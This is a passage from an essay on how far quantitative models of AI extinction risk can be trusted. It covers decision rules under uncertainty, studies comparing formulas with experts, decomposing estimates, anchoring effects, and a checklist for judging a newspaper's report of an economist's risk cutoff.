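Lashkari, discussing Jones's paper on safety spending, made the bluntest case for using models, arguing that researchers should not abandon important problems for lack of data. Lashkari also listed many weaknesses, including possible biases in the surveys of extinction risk and the assumption that every existential catastrophe ends in death, and asked whether people should dislike unknown odds more than known ones. One rule that reflects this dislike is to evaluate each option at the least favourable probability in the plausible range, then choose the option with the best result. If the risk could be anywhere from 1%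 to 20%, a planner with Jones's baseline inputs would use 20% and refuse AI. The rule avoids averaging guesses, but it makes the decision depend on the most pessimistic estimate that anyone considers plausible.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement for decades, and formulas usually do at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in which formulas and experts predicted the same kind of outcome, such as a diagnosis or a student's performance. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%.

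The formulas often did not need precise weights. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant facts with equal weights could beat expert judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. This seems encouraging for models with unknown coefficients if they are sums like Dawes's, where a wrong weight has a limited effect. Jones's formula instead divides by the gap between the discount rate and population growth, so a small error can raise a moderate cutoff to 100%.

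A more basic reason these results transfer poorly to AI is that the studies measured success over many similar cases with known outcomes, and transformative AI has no past cases to fit. A bank that predicts which of 10,000 borrowers will repay finds out within a few years. It can then drop the facts that did not matter and compare its formula with its loan officers on new borrowers. If transformative AI causes extinction, nobody will be able to learn from the outcome. Even a good outcome would be weak evidence that the risk had been low, since a gamble with a 30% chance of extinction turns out well 70% of the time.

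Nobody has fitted Jones's formula to outcomes either. Economists chose its equations and many of its inputs by judgement, so the comparison is between an expert who does the arithmetic and one who does not. Evidence about unaided arithmetic is therefore more relevant than Grove's. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. In some tests, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. Someone who guesses the result of 40 years of 10% growth is likely to underestimate it in the same way, and can avoid the mistake by using a calculator.

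### Breaking an estimate into parts

Models also divide a hard question into smaller ones. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether this improves people's estimates. It did when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but for more familiar quantities it often made the estimates worse.

Splitting an estimate into parts can make it more or less accurate, depending on how well people judge the parts. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, and the quantity is also the product of three parts. If each part is typically wrong by a factor of 3, in either direction, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. Even if all three errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 27, which is still better than the direct guess. But if each part is typically wrong by a factor of 20, the product is typically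 wrong by a factor of about 180, which is worse than the direct guess.

Growth after AI is extreme and uncertain, but its parts may be no easier to estimate than the whole. People can look up the price of computing hardware, but not the share of tasks that will always need a human. The subjects in these experiments also answered questions with known answers, so researchers could see when estimating the parts had helped.

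Dividing a risk into steps can introduce error. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 model of AI risk, which a commenter offered in reply to Cowen, multiplies the probabilities of six steps. Lowering each probability from 90% to 80% halves the result, from 53% to 26%. The commenter also thought a chain of events was a poor model of this danger, because a catastrophe might happen in several ways and a single chain leaves the others out.

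### How a published number affects its readers

An arbitrary number can influence people even when they know it is arbitrary. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Arbitrary numbers can influence experts too. Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter, and the sentences averaged about five months after a roll of 3 and eight months after a roll of 9.

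A published risk cutoff could have the same effect, even if its author says the inputs are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's medians will anchor later forecasts, so that estimates converge without new evidence. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers in his paper on when to launch superintelligence, but the dice result suggests that such requests have limited effect.

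People without a model also anchor, for example on a famous scientist's remark or last year's survey. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading a model like Jones's makes people's decisions about AI better or worse. Until someone does, readers can reasonably guard against anchoring by writing down their own estimate before reading a model, and authors can do so by publishing several results together so that no single one becomes the anchor. The numbers can also mislead in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

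### A checklist for published models

A reader who cannot rebuild a model can still ask six questions about it. Suppose a newspaper reports, "Advanced AI is worth a one-in-three risk of human extinction, a Stanford economist has found." The figure comes from the simple version of Jones's model, with growth of 10% a year, a yearly extinction risk of 1% and a gamma of 1.

| Question | Sign of failure | The newspaper's sentence |
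|---|---|---|
| How far does the answer range? | a headline number stands alone | fails: the total risk is 4% with a gamma of 2, and zero if the yearly risk is 2% |
| Who counts? | nobody states whose lives and incomes the model covers | fails: everyone consumes as much as the average American |
| Does the answer hang on an assumed distribution? | another distribution with the same average changes it | fails: a yearly risk equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% gives about 40% |
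| Which options are missing? | people can only accept or refuse | fails: the planner cannot pause or pay for safety, and the economy stands still without AI |
| Can other people rerun it? | the code or equations are unavailable | passes: a pocket calculator is enough |
| Is the conclusion stronger than the weakest input? | firm findings rest on invented numbers | fails: Jones calls the yearly risk "completely made up" |

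A range is more useful when the author explains what the headline number measures. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the average is 3.1%, far from either possibility. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the world is probably like, but a planner who maximises expected welfare in Jones's richer model should still use it, because the value of adopting AI falls in proportion to the risk.

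The newspaper's figure also depends on who is counted, so calling the risk "worth it" is incomplete without saying for whom. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a total risk of 37%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept 28%.

Publishing code matters more when nobody can check a model by hand. Houlden took 16 months to announce an error that had hidden worthwhile pauses. Without the code, other people would have had little chance of finding it sooner.

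The newspaper is responsible for most of these failures. Jones reports several values of gamma and says which inputs he invented. The newspaper could more fairly have written, "If AI raised incomes by 10% a year, and each year of using it had a 1% chance of killing everyone, one economic formula would justify accepting a total extinction risk of 33%, and another 4%."
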